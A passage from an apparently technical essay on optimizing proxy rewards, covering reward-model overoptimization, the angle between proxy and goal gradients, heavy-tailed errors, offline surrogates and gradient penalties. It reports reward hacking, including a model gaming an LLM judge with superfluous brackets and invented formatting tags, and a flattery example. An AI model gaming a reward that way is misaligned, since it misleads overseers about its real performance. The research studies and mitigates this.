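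The slope of the first curve is α − 2βd. It falls steadily, reaches zero at d = α/2β, and is negative from then on. At twice that distance the whole gain is gone, just as for a push in a fixed direction across a bowl. The slope of the second curve is α − β − β log d, which falls quickly at first and more slowly later. (That formula cannot hold at the very start, where it gives an infinite slope.)

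The early rise is hard to reconcile with premise 2, which implies that the gold reward's average slope at the start would be zero. Premise 2 does fairly describe reward models that have learned almost nothing. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance, and optimizing them hardly improved the gold reward.

The later fall in gold reward shows that the sideways part of each step has an effect, because otherwise the gold reward could level off but never drop. When the steps are small, a falling gold reward means that the direction of travel now has a negative cosine with the goal's gradient. Unrelated noise in the proxy does not explain the fall, since the expected gold reward keeps rising when the errors are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those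 in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

In reinforcement learning, making the reward model larger reduced β but left α almost unchanged. Larger proxies therefore diverged from the goal more slowly, though the steady part of the growth was about the same. The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with six billion weights gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same K for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. If random directions among the weights caused the failure, five times as many weights should have made a visible difference.

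In these experiments, penalizing K during training worked like early stopping. It made training settle sooner but did not improve the gold reward attainable at a given distance.

### Following the cosine along the path

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, provide the mathematics to connect these curves to the angle. They consider training that maximizes the average proxy score minus λ times K. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(P/λ), where P is the answer's proxy score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means harder optimization. They prove that the gain in gold reward is exactly

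covariance of G and e^(P/λ) / average of e^(P/λ),

where both are taken over the original model's answers to a prompt.

When optimization is weak, e^(P/λ) is nearly a straight-line function of P, and the formula reduces to

gain ≈ ρσ√(2K).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and ρ is its correlation with the proxy. In the space of behaviours, this correlation is also the cosine between the two gradients. The gold curve therefore starts as a straight line in √K, with a slope proportional to the cosine. If the two rewards had a joint normal distribution, the line would stay straight however hard one optimized. A bend means the rewards are related differently among the answers the new model favours.

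Suppose half of a model's answers are poor, with a gold reward of 0, and half are good, with a gold reward of 1. The proxy scores all of these correctly. But one answer in a thousand is harmful flattery, which has a gold reward of −1 and gets 3 from the proxy. The formula gives these results:

| Strength of optimization, 1/λ | Share of flattery | Average proxy score | Average gold reward | Cosine | Angle |
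|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 14° |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 50° |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 85° |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.72 | −0.54 | 123° |
| 3 | 43% | 1.84 | 0.10 | −0.95 | 162° |

The proxy starts out well aligned with the goal, becomes perpendicular to it when the gold reward peaks, and ends up almost opposed to it. When an optimizer follows the proxy's gradient smoothly, the angle always passes through 90 degrees at such a peak, because the goal stops rising there. So optimization alone can make a proxy orthogonal to its goal. This example has only three kinds of answer, so high dimension plays no part in it.

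The danger is also very hard to detect at the start. A sample of eight answers from the original model would include flattery less than 1% of the time. In any sample without flattery that contains both good and poor answers, the measured correlation would be perfect.

Training on a proxy multiplies the weight an answer would have received from the gold reward by e^(error/λ). This is why Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the penalty for using a proxy as exponential in the error and in 1/λ. Flattery has an error of 4, so its factor is about 55 when 1/λ is 1 and about 163,000 when 1/λ is 3.

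Averaging several proxies works well against such errors because it divides the exponent. If only one of four proxies overrates flattery, the average error is 1, and the factor at the strongest setting drops from 163,000 to 20. Flattery then scores no better than a poor answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as more independently drawn proxies are averaged, the result of training approaches the result of training on their common mean, with a difference that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of proxies. As with the averaged gradients of retrained classifiers, averaging does not remove shared errors, which are common among reward models fine-tuned from the same base model.

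Their experiments compared training methods with the largest reward gain possible at each K, but did not test proxies or averaging. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while three widely used training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short. Much of their K evidently comes from changes that do little even for the reward they are training on. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that reinforcement learning used far more K than best-of-n, though the two methods looked similar in a plot of gold reward against proxy score. Distance travelled is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize a proxy.

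### How the turning point depends on the data

A proxy trained on more comparisons should stay useful for longer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much longer. In their model, the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in gold reward is at most

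σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

One limit arises because staying within a distance K of the original model restricts how strongly one can favour the best answers, so growth is like √K. The other arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. The developer knows nothing about answers that appear in no comparison, so favouring them gains nothing on average.

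Growth proportional to √K is a straight line when plotted against d, so the slope is constant and the angle does not worsen. The useful growth ends when K reaches about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling M raises this limit by only 0.69. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by just 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated best-of-n on new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, a curve in √M explained 80%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The data strongly support very slow growth but barely distinguish √log M from log M. The evidence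 for √log M was somewhat better with the two larger proxies.

This theory explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so an answer about which nothing is known gets an average score. With such a proxy, harder optimization never lowers the gold reward on average. Real reward models can instead give very high scores to unfamiliar answers, as the flattery example assumes, and optimization then selects those answers.

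Developers can also collect new comparisons as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning implies that splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. This result assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail once the rounds become very short.

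### When hard selection still helps

Kwa and colleagues' results on heavy-tailed errors, mentioned earlier, concern the limit of extreme selection. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also analysed what happens as selection increases towards that limit. Both analyses assume that the proxy equals the goal plus an independent error.

| Goal | Error | The goal as selection gets harder |
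|---|---|---|
| bell curve | bell curve | keeps rising |
| evenly spread between 0 and 1 | exponential | rises, then stays level |
| evenly spread between 0 and 1 | power law | rises, then falls back to the unselected average |

Huge errors are rare under a power law, but much more common than under a bell curve. Among options that score above a high threshold, those with a lower goal value needed a larger error to reach it. With a power law, the larger the error an option needed, the further it tends to overshoot the threshold. The worst options in the selected group therefore tend to have the highest scores, and the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative even though the error is independent of the goal. With an exponential error, the average overshoot is the same however large an error was needed, so the correlation is zero.

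Such errors can matter long before selection becomes extreme. For a bounded goal with power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of options than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before selection. For a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if the goal also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the errors, the correlation among the top options approaches 1 as selection gets harder, so harder selection is the right choice.

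Limiting K does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, and a language model raises the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The average proxy score rises by at least 1, yet K is only about 0.013. The other 99.9% of answers are as good as before, so the gold reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small K.

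If the error is independent of the goal, however, selection in these models can at worst bring no improvement. Selection can make the outcome worse only if the error is related to the goal, as it is for flattery. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. Selecting harder then lowers the expected value of the goal without limit.

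Dependence between the error and the goal can also spoil the outcome when the errors are light-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except where the goal is between −1 and 1, where it has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middling options, because a large error is far more common than an exceptional goal value. As selection gets harder, the expected goal approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because options at the top of the middling range need the smallest errors to score highly. The example still supports their point. If the same error had applied to every option, the expected goal would have grown without limit, so making the proxy more accurate for the best and worst options made hard selection far less useful.

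Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why the gold reward fell in Gao's experiments, since the reward models that Kwa's team examined looked light-tailed. Answers that exploit the proxy's errors may have features that people dislike. Kwa's team suggests trying to build reward models whose errors lie in directions "orthogonal to human preferences", so that an answer could score higher than it deserves without becoming worse.

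## Can a proxy be trained so that its gradient follows the goal's?

Projection onto data directions, smaller starting weights, L2 regularization and averaging several proxies all remove unreliable parts of a proxy's gradient, but finding the goal's slope where the proxy lacks it requires measuring the goal. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen improved their proxies by fitting them to the goal's slopes, which they could calculate because the goal was a network. If the goal can only be measured by making a change and observing the result, each measurement gives the slope in a single direction, and the factory has 10,000 directions.

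### The cost of measuring slopes

Suppose inspectors can measure the usefulness of a day's nails exactly. The manager picks m random directions at right angles to one another, makes a tiny change along each, and notes how usefulness responds. Call the directions u₁, …, uₘ and the measured slopes s₁, …, sₘ. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, show that the direction with the largest squared cosine one can then construct is

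s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₘuₘ,

which is the projection of ∇G onto the measured directions. The cosine between a vector and its projection is the projection's length divided by the vector's length. Here the projection's squared length is s₁² + … + sₘ², and since no direction is special, each of these squares averages |∇G|²/n. The squared cosine therefore averages m/n, and the cosine is about √(m/n).

| Slopes measured, m | Factory, n = 10,000 | Gradient in 100 known dimensions | Model with 7 billion weights |
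|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.000012 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.00006 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00012 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0012 |

Even a single measurement is useful, because it shows which direction along the measured line raises the goal. The cosine is still about 0.01, but it is now never negative, so the small gains from each step add up. On the bowl-shaped goal, each step of the best length closes a fraction m/n of the remaining shortfall. Closing 63% of the shortfall therefore takes about n/m steps, or about n slope measurements in total, however the manager divides them among the steps. Cheng and colleagues' bounds for a wider class of smooth goals with no false peaks have the same property.

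A poor proxy can reduce this bill. If the manager also measures the goal's slope along the proxy's gradient, and the cosine between the two gradients is c, the expected squared cosine of the estimate becomes

c² + (1 − c²) m/(n − 1).

In the factory, a proxy with a cosine of 0.1 adds as much as 100 random measurements. A cosine of −0.1 is just as useful, because the measurement shows the sign. A proxy at the random level of 0.01 adds only as much as one random measurement, and using it also takes one measurement. This method corrects the direction, and a bad proxy can do little harm, but it requires fresh measurements of the goal at every step.

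Knowing the structure of the problem helps much more. If the manager knows that the goal's gradient lies in a particular set of k dimensions, they can take all m measurements there, and the same derivation gives a cosine of √(m/k). With k = 100, a hundred measurements recover the gradient completely. The manager must know which dimensions these are, because random directions drawn from the full space would still give √(m/n). If the chosen set contains only a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the cosine can't exceed 0.5. Cheng and colleagues note that restricting a search in this way rules out convergence to the true optimum.

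For language models, *Hyper-ES* (2026) builds a small search space from descent directions, on the grounds that random changes to the weights are nearly perpendicular to the best direction. If those descent directions come from training on a proxy, the search space will leave out whatever the proxy leaves out.

### Noisy judges

People can rarely measure a goal exactly. Suppose the inspectors can only compare two batches of nails, and they pick the more useful one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in usefulness. (Reward models are usually trained under the same assumption about human judgements.) The inspectors are right 73% of the time when Δ is 1 and 50.25% of the time when Δ is 0.01.

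If a step along ∇G would add one unit of usefulness, a step of the same length in a random direction typically changes usefulness by 0.01. Estimating the slope in one such direction, with an error no larger than the slope itself, takes about 40,000 comparisons. Estimating it in all 10,000 directions takes 400 million, and the cosine between the estimated gradient and ∇G is then only about 0.71, because half of the estimate's squared length is noise.

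If the gradient lies in 100 known dimensions, the typical difference is 0.1 and each direction needs only 400 comparisons, so reaching the same cosine takes 40,000 comparisons in total. With noisy judges and a fixed step length, the number of comparisons needed grows as the square of the number of dimensions. Whether a proxy can be trained to follow the gradient of a human goal therefore depends on whether that gradient lies in a small number of known dimensions.

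Larger changes are easier to judge, but they also make the goal's slope harder to separate from its curvature. One solution is to compare changed versions with one another instead of with the original. In many dimensions, random changes all have nearly the same length, so if the goal curves about equally in most directions, curvature lowers it by nearly the same amount for each version. Differences between the versions then mostly reflect the slope.

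Evolution strategies make copies of a model, add random noise to the weights of each, score the copies, and move the model by the average of the noise, weighted by relative score. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reported that 30 copies per step were enough to train language models with billions of weights. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) described training a model with about seven billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and number puzzles. For most of a run, all 30 copies were worse than the current model, yet the current model kept improving.

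In a landscape with a constant slope and no measurement noise, they calculate that the sideways part of each update is √((n − 1)/30) times as long as the useful part, or about 15,000 times as long for seven billion weights. But with their settings, the averaged update is about 11 times shorter than the noise in any one copy. By the two-part formula for slope and curvature, it should cause about 1/120 as much curvature damage as that noise, while moving half as far along the gradient as the noise typically moves one copy.

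This calculation explains how the model can improve when every copy is worse, but not how it improves so fast. If the score curved equally in all seven billion directions, closing 63% of the shortfall with 30 measurements per step would take over 200 million steps, and these runs took 500. Most of the sideways movement must therefore be in directions that hardly affect the score, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning depends on few directions.

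The experiment also shows why the judge's sensitivity matters. When Dailey and colleagues made the noise four to ten times smaller, some copies beat the current model, but training progressed much more slowly because the differences in score were too small to measure reliably. The goal was also easy to measure, because a program could grade the answers. Each step scored 30 copies on 800 problems, so a run of 500 steps needed 12 million graded answers, which is too many for a panel of people. If a reward model graded the answers instead, the method would estimate the reward model's gradient, including its errors.

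### Learning slopes from old records

In offline design optimization, engineers can't take new measurements. In *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024) try to recover the goal's gradient from differences between designs already on record, using a method called MATCH-OPT.

1. Sort the recorded designs into bands by performance and draw one from each band, which gives a path of rising performance.
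2. For each pair of neighbours on the path, add up the surrogate's slopes along the straight line from one design to the other.
3. Adjust the surrogate until this sum matches the recorded rise in performance, while also penalizing errors in the predicted values.
4. Follow the finished surrogate's gradient from 128 starting designs.

The method uses the fact that the slopes along a line between two points must add up to the difference in value between them. Suppose two factory records differ by 2 notches of wire speed and 1 notch of mould size, and their usefulness differs by 11. If the slopes are constant, then 2 × (slope for speed) + (slope for size) = 11. The true slopes of 4 and 3 satisfy this equation, but so do 5 and 1. Each pair of records gives one equation, and N records give at most N − 1 independent ones. For a linear goal, 1,000 records scattered at random in the factory's 10,000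 dimensions would give a cosine of about 0.32 between the proxy's gradient and the goal's without further assumptions.

Hoang and colleagues justify gradient matching with a theorem. Compare two searches that start from the same design and take T steps of size η, one along the surrogate's gradient and one along the goal's. Let ε be the length of the largest difference between the two gradients anywhere, L the goal's steepest slope, and μ the fastest rate at which the goal's gradient changes with distance. Then the final values of the goal differ by at most

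T η L (1 + ημ)^(T−1) ε.

Each step adds at most ηε to the distance between the two searches because the proxy's gradient differs from the goal's, and multiplies the existing distance by at most 1 + ημ because the goal's gradient differs between the two locations. After T steps the distance is at most Tη(1 + ημ)^(T−1)ε, so the goal's values at the two locations differ by at most L times that.

The bound is informative only for short searches with a small gradient gap. With L = μ = 1, ε = 0.1 and many tiny steps, a search with Tη = 1 can raise the goal by at most 1, and the bound on the loss is 0.27. With Tη = 5, the goal can rise by at most 5, but the bound is 74. Perpendicular gradients of equal length differ by 1.41 times that length, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them, even over short distances. The theorem also compares the surrogate's search with a search along the true gradient,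 not with the best possible design.

There is a further gap between the theorem and the method. Hoang and colleagues prove that a loss of zero makes the gradients equal, but only for a loss taken over all possible designs. Let h be the surrogate's error in value. Step 3 compares the difference in h between two designs with zero. The average of (h(x) − h(x′))² over all pairs is exactly twice the variance of h, so if every pair counted equally, gradient matching would be ordinary fitting of values with a free constant, which can leave large slope errors even when value errors are small. MATCH-OPT differs from such fitting in its choice of pairs.

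The benchmark results are decent. Each score below is for the best of 128 proposed designs, scaled so that 0 is the worst value in a larger hidden dataset and 1 is the best.

| Task | Plain surrogate | MATCH-OPT | Best of the ten methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a four-legged "ant" robot (60 numbers) | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Body of another walking robot (56 numbers) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
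| Controller of a hopping robot (5,126 numbers) | 0.78 | 1.57 | 2.27 |
| Superconducting material (86 numbers) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| DNA sequence of length 8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DNA sequence of length 10 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

MATCH-OPT came first on only one task but had the best average rank, 2.8 out of ten, compared with 6.0 for the plain surrogate. It also had the best average rank for the median proposed design, at 3.5. These scores don't show whether a smaller angle between the surrogate's gradient and the true one was responsible, since nobody can compute the true gradient in these tasks.

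Hoang and colleagues measured gradient errors on a test function with four inputs. MATCH-OPT's gradients were no more accurate than those from ordinary fitting on points spread like the training data, but were more accurate on points with a smaller spread. The points in this second group have the same centre as the training data, so they lie in the middle of it, although Hoang and colleagues describe them as outside it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about unexplored regions, where a surrogate most needs improvement. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the recorded designs and the near-optimal ones as the dominant source of error, and treats it as an intrinsic limit of working from records.

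### Comparing near neighbours

Pairs of similar designs reveal more about slopes than distant pairs do. In the earlier example, the goal is x and the rippled proxy is x + 0.1 sin(100x). Between two points one unit apart, the goal differs by 1 and the ripple typically contributes about 0.1. Between two points 0.01 apart, the goal differs by 0.01 and the ripple typically contributes about 0.07. The ripple therefore barely affects a loss computed from distant pairs but dominates one computed from close pairs.

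Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, train a surrogate by comparing each design only with its nearest neighbours. They tested how this affects the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the true one, using a simulated network of oscillators whose exact gradient they could calculate. With 1,000 examples, the cosine of that angle was more than 10% higher than with ordinary fitting for seven inputs, and more than 8% higher for ten. The length of the gradient error was lower by more than 27% and 20%, respectively.

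Near neighbours are hard to find in many dimensions. If the factory's 10,000 settings vary independently by about one notch each, two records are typically 141 notches apart, and the nearest of 1,000 other records is about 139 away. Momeni and colleagues avoid this problem in their larger tests by measuring the goal again during the search, so new examples accumulate around the current design. In one test, they adjusted 3,600 numbers to split a laser beam in two. After 200 rounds, the remaining error was 0.090 with locality-aware fitting and 0.117 with ordinary fitting of the same surrogate. In a circuit design task with ten variables, the locality-aware surrogate did better after 50 rounds than the ordinary one after 200.

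These methods correct the direction of the proxy's gradient within the region they sample. They suit simulators, which can evaluate thousands of nearly identical designs and register tiny differences. When people compare two cases, a closer pair reflects the slope more directly, but it is harder to tell which case is better.

### Synthetic goals when records are few

MATCH-OPT also needs plenty of data. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gave ten methods only the worst 1% of the recorded designs in each of six tasks. MATCH-OPT ranked 6.9 on average, behind the plain surrogate at 5.2.

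The OptBias method makes up for the missing data with invented goals. It fits smooth functions to the few real records using a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that treats nearby designs as having similar values. Varying the model's settings gives a family of plausible goals. OptBias moves up and down each of these functions to produce paths of increasing value, then applies gradient matching to the paths. It trains the surrogate so that a single small adjustment will fit it to any one of the invented goals. Finally, it adjusts the surrogate to the real records.

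OptBias ranked first on four tasks and second on the other two, for an average rank of 1.3. On the ant robot it scored 0.96, compared with 0.86 for MATCH-OPT and 0.73 for the plain surrogate. The training procedure mattered as much as the synthetic data. When Fadhel and colleagues trained on the same synthetic goals in the ordinary way, scores on four of the six tasks fell to MATCH-OPT's level.

The synthetic goals contain no new information about the real one. They extend the records by assuming that the goal is smooth and resembles the family. In the usual Gaussian process, similarity depends only on distance, so the slope of the fitted function at any recorded design is a combination of differences between records. Every synthetic goal is therefore flat in a direction that the records never explore. OptBias can correct the surrogate's direction where the smoothness assumption is accurate,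 but it can't detect that a setting nobody has touched is ruining the nails. Whether human values are smooth in this sense depends on how one measures the similarity of two outcomes.

### Penalizing steep gradients

Another approach keeps the proxy and changes how the language model trains on it. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this often happens on sharp peaks of the proxy. If two similar answers have similar true quality but very different proxy scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A broad, flat peak contains few such pairs.

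They therefore maximize J − γ|∇J|², where J is the average proxy score, ∇J is the policy gradient, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's gradient, they compute ∇J, shift the weights slightly along it, compute ∇J again and use the difference. In one experiment, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for generating the answers.

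The penalty acts on the way up a peak. At the top, the gradient is zero however sharp the peak is, so the penalty is zero too. In one dimension the update becomes J′(1 − 2γJ″), which reverses direction where the upward curvature J″ exceeds 1/(2γ). The foot of a sharp peak curves upward steeply, so the optimizer turns back before climbing the peak.

In the clearest test, Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judge was another Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, which saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The true reward was the share of test problems the trained model solved.

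| Training | Model with 0.5 billion weights | Model with 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Language-model judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, penalty on distance from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, penalty on the gradient | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Exact checking of answers, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to get undeservedly high scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and made-up formatting tags, and the gradient norm grew as the true reward collapsed. The gradient penalty recovered much of the lost reward, though checking answers exactly still worked better.

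The evidence is less direct on TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts. A gold reward model represented the goal, and the method reset the reference point of the distance penalty to the current model at regular intervals. Within each interval the gradient grew and then shrank, and the reward model's error shrank with it. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with one billion weights, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for one with 2.8 billion. The share rose from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smaller of two Qwen models, but resets made no real difference for the larger (82.5% and 82.0%). Resets also let a model move further from where it began, but Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the distance penalty alone did not produce the same gains.

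*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a related penalty for design problems. The penalty limits how much the surrogate's average prediction changes when its weights change slightly, and it improved existing methods by up to 9.6%.

None of these penalties uses information about the goal's slope. The usual penalty on distance only limits how far the model moves. The gradient penalty can change the model's route without limiting distance, but it depends only on the proxy's steepness. It therefore needs no measurements of the goal, which makes it the easiest of these methods to apply to human goals.

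In exchange, it relies on the proxy's errors being sharp and the goal being smooth. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it may favour flat but wrong peaks, though they did not observe this. A reward model that slightly overrates longer answers would have this kind of error, because its score rises gently over a wide range of lengths. They also concede that the true reward in mathematics may not be smooth, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.
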